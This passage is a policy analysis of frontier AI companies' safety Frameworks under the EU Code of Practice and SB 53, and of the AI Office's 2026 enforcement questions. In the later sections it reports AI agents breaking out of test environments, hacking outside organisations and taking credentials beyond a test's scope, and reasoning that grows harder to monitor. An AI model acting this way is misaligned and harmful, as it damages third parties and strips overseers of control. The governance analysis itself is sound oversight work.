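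OpenAI's processes apply to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight (wording similar to SB 53's). Measure 4.2 of the Code is broader and requires acceptable risk for developing and using any model with systemic risk. OpenAI's firm commitment covers release. If the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The document does not define an acceptable level of risk or explain how OpenAI judges the combined risk from several sources.

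In other places the legal document is stricter than the voluntary one. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm on the scale set by California, far below the thousands of casualties in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the legal threshold but not the voluntary one. OpenAI also treats a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Both practices are reasonable forms of the safety margin the Code requires, although the document gives no figures for the size of these margins.

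### The role of OpenAI Ireland

For EU purposes, the provider of OpenAI's models is its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. That company is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk. A separate American company is responsible for complying with SB 53.

Giving oversight to the board of the legal provider fits the wording of Measure 8.1, but whether it fits the measure's purpose depends on what the Irish directors can do. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. In the 2025 version, that appendix left the decision to OpenAI's leadership and the parent organisation's board. Nothing in the public text gives the Irish board the power to delay a release. If the directors receive reports but cannot change a decision, the AI Office could fairly ask what their oversight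 adds.

The text also does not specify whose approval completes an update. Several executives can propose updates, the legal department runs the process, and both the Irish board and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board see material changes "for oversight". Under the Code, the company has five business days from confirmation to inform the AI Office, so the full Framework needs a clearer rule.

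OpenAI will publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. This satisfies California's SB 53, but the much shorter deadline for giving the AI Office the new text still applies. OpenAI's yearly Framework assessment includes a plan to remedy any failures to follow the Framework, as the Code requires. However, OpenAI counts the 12 months from the dates SB 53 and the Code took effect, while the Code counts from when a model is placed on the market. The difference is unlikely to matter much because OpenAI releases models so often.

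OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the Model Reports on its most capable models every six months, with an exception for models whose capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception covers only models that have not changed at all, so the added word lets OpenAI skip a report after a change it considers minor.

### Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google DeepMind has kept its rules in the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 22 September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, ten weeks after the Code made a tier for that risk compulsory. The new critical level covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The level is defined in words, so somebody still has to decide what counts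 as "substantially". But it shows that a company can publish a tier for manipulation, which weakens the argument that the subject is too new for one.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework followed in April 2026 and introduced Tracked Capability Levels and a higher security level. The higher level would help close a gap between the company's policy and the Code, since the level it recommended in July 2025 was probably too low.

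Google does not appear to have publicly named either version, or any other document, as its Framework under the Code. The AI Office may have received the Frontier Safety Framework with additions, or a separate text. Outsiders can therefore learn less about Google's compliance from its policy than they can about OpenAI's from its summary, even though Google's policy contains a manipulation threshold that OpenAI's summary lacks.

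### Other signatories

Among the other signatories, xAI stands out most for its numerical thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the company's August 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets these limits. However, the tests measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, whereas the Code's tiers have to reflect what it can do without them. A model could refuse 96 per cent of dangerous questions and still be able to answer all of them if its restrictions were removed. The dishonesty limit is also generous, since a model could be dishonest in 49 per cent of cases and still meet it. METR's list includes company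 frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon but not from Mistral. None of the three appears to have publicly identified a document as its Framework under the Code.

### Separate documents for law and policy

Anthropic and OpenAI are separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Each company now has a single public text for California and the EU, and Anthropic also mentions New York's RAISE Act. Google DeepMind's revisions do not publicly show a comparable split.

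The companies have understandable reasons for the division. SB 53 and the Code both oblige a company to follow the framework it writes, so every ambitious promise in a legal document risks a breach. A voluntary policy can include goals the company may miss, and the company can change it quickly, as Anthropic did four times between April and July 2026. It can also focus on the dangers the company considers greatest, which is the reason Anthropic gave for not expanding its policy to address every obligation it faces.

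With the two documents separated, some subjects now appear only in the one written for legal compliance. Anthropic's policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, but its compliance framework still does. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025 and added it to its compliance framework a year later, as harmful manipulation. Without the Code, neither company would have had much reason to keep manipulation in a safety framework, since California does not require it.

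The arrangement fits poorly with the Code's standard of quality, however. OpenAI designed its legal document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and leaves practices that go further to the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise reserves its view of best practice for its voluntary policy. But Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, which is a higher standard than best practice, and OpenAI promises to keep its legal document state of the art. If a company's voluntary policy contains a better method of assessing or limiting a systemic risk than its Framework does, the AI Office can ask why the Framework omits it.

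## The AI Office's supervision since August 2026

The European Commission sent its first formal questions to AI developers in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It asked about subjects that a Framework should cover, such as security and outside testing, but it has not said that it requested the Frameworks themselves.

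Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures, up to a recall. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can issue a second one, after which the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The detailed procedure, in force since 10 August, lets a company comment on preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission also announced reporting channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

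### The information requests of August 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, including against theft by people or by an AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

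Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions. Other reports do not distinguish the companies asked about copyright from those asked about safety. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), mentions more than 30 requests, mostly about safety and copyright. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's more detailed account, which comes from Virkkunen herself, suggests that the safety questions went to a smaller group.

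The Commission did not name any recipients at the time. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. In October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It is unclear whether she meant the August letters or later ones.

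Neither Virkkunen's account nor these news reports mention Frameworks among the documents requested. The AI Office should not need to ask a signatory for its Framework, because the Code already requires the company to provide it. Developers that have not signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no such obligation and can only describe their own practices. The office would probably learn more by asking signatories for records of their yearly Framework assessments. The Commission has not said whether it has asked for these records.

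### The autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that Google reported a similar incident on 18 September. All three companies have signed the Code.

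OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The reports do not identify the documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included an updated Framework.

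On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the Commission's first requests also asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission had called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and AI that improves itself. Panel members warned that many incidents may go unreported and that leading developers' safety practices are inadequate for the models they are building, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

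The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The third question is the most closely related to the Framework duty. If a company had changed its Framework because of an incident, the AI Office should already have learned from the changelog what changed and why. The office may have received such an update and still asked, to find out what the company was doing in practice. A company with a good changelog would have had much of its answer ready.

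According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of its ability to monitor reasoning. In OpenAI's published summary of its Framework, the upper risk tiers for loss of control depend partly on whether a model can evade monitoring, so weaker monitoring makes it harder for OpenAI to know which tier a model has reached.

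On 4 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). The story came from Bloomberg, whose sources said the Commission might open formal proceedings in December or wait until January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

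### What such an incident requires under the Code

An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another organisation raises two of the four specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. Such an escape will usually give a signatory reasonable grounds for an early Framework assessment, because it is a serious incident or near miss that probably indicates an unacceptable risk.

A company could reply that the test version lacked the safeguards of the public one, or that the agent mistook a real system for part of the exercise. Google gave the second explanation, saying its model had taken the credentials it guessed to be within the scope of the test. This may show that the model was not trying to escape, but it does not show that the company could contain it, and an agent that attacks the wrong target by mistake is still dangerous. The lack of safeguards is also a weak defence,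 because the Code's risk tiers have to reflect what a model can do without safeguards.

Even if the risk from the model were acceptable, the company would have to consider whether the incident had undermined its Framework. A Framework that relies on testing dangerous abilities safely is less adequate if the tests can harm outsiders.

The wording of a company's own rules determines what it has to record in the adherence review. The invented company in the earlier example allows only vetted staff to use a tier 2 model internally, and only on systems isolated from the company's network. Suppose such a model reaches the internet during a hacking test and breaks into another firm's server.

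If someone left the test machine connected to the company's network, the company broke its own rule. In its review, the company would have to record the lapse and its cause, such as a badly configured server. If the lapse could easily happen again, the company would also have to plan a remedy, perhaps an automatic check of all connections before each test.

But the machine might have been isolated from the company's network and still connected to the internet. The company would then have followed its Framework and have no lapse to record. The flaw would be in the rule, so the company would address it in the review of the Framework's adequacy, by requiring isolation from the internet as well. A company with vague rules will have fewer lapses to record, so the AI Office should read the two parts of an assessment together.

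A late or missing incident report raises a similar problem. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. An adherence review would have to cover such an omission only if the company's Framework describes incident reporting, which the Code does not clearly require. The omission could still breach the separate duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c).

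**When the AI Office would see an update.** Suppose the invented company discovers the break-in on Monday 5 October 2026. The dates might then run as follows:

| Step | Date in the example | Deadline in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 October | Five days after learning that the model was involved |
| Finish the Framework assessment | 30 October | No fixed number of days |
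| Confirm the updated Framework | 13 November | Without undue delay |
| Give the AI Office the new text | 20 November | Five business days after confirmation |

The AI Office would receive the updated Framework almost six weeks after the incident report. A company could take longer without missing a fixed deadline, although the office could object to undue delay. If the company concluded that its Framework needed no change, the office would receive no new version and would have to ask for the assessment to find out why.

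### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Euronews reported that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic took place before the companies placed the models on the EU market. The Commission's power to act on them is therefore in dispute.

Lawyers who doubt that power rely on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", said Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, according to Bot Mutiny. Scannell also considered it a stretch to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The definition in Article 3(11) supports him, because it requires someone to supply a system for its intended purpose, and hacking third parties is not a test agent's intended purpose. The recital that ties providers' obligations to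 a model's placement on the market also supports the view that the Act doesn't cover testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The best support for this position is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Recital 114 refers to measures along the entire lifecycle of a model. Signatories of the Code accept the same principle in one of its recitals, which expressly includes development before release.

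An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in the Euronews report, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy but fits the text less well. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether someone has placed the model on the market or put it into service, not on where the damage occurs. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 3(57) defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an accident. The definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market, but it describes the risks providers must manage and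 does not address the exemption.

Scannell's reading therefore seems stronger for a model that has never been released. The Commission has a better case if the company later releases the model or already sells a closely related one. The incident is then evidence about a model on the market, and Article 55(1)(b) requires the company to take that evidence into account. The AI Office could ask whether the company's assessment of the released model reflected what went wrong in testing, without having to claim authority over the test itself.

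Signatories have promised to manage risk throughout development, but this does not settle the dispute, because companies can be fined only for breaching the Act. If Article 2(8) covers an incident, a company that fails to reassess its Framework afterwards could break the Code without risking a fine.

Timing is a further obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents in July, before Article 101 allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models. The companies could object on that ground to a fine for the escapes themselves. The Commission would be safer concentrating on their conduct since 2 August, including whether they reassessed the risks, improved their safeguards and answered its questions accurately. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

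### What the public cannot see

No signatory appears to have published the unredacted Framework it gave the AI Office, and the Commission does not appear to have published a finding on whether any Framework is adequate. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the office has asked a company to change its risk tiers, questioned its forecasts or found its Framework satisfactory.

OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its public document, so if it changed its rules on containing models after the summer, a description should appear there. But outsiders would not see changes that OpenAI considered immaterial, or details that appear only in the unredacted text.

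Some of this confidentiality protects the safeguards, but it also makes the AI Office's own checks more important. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Such teams could check whether a test environment was isolated, which the AI Office cannot learn from a Framework alone.
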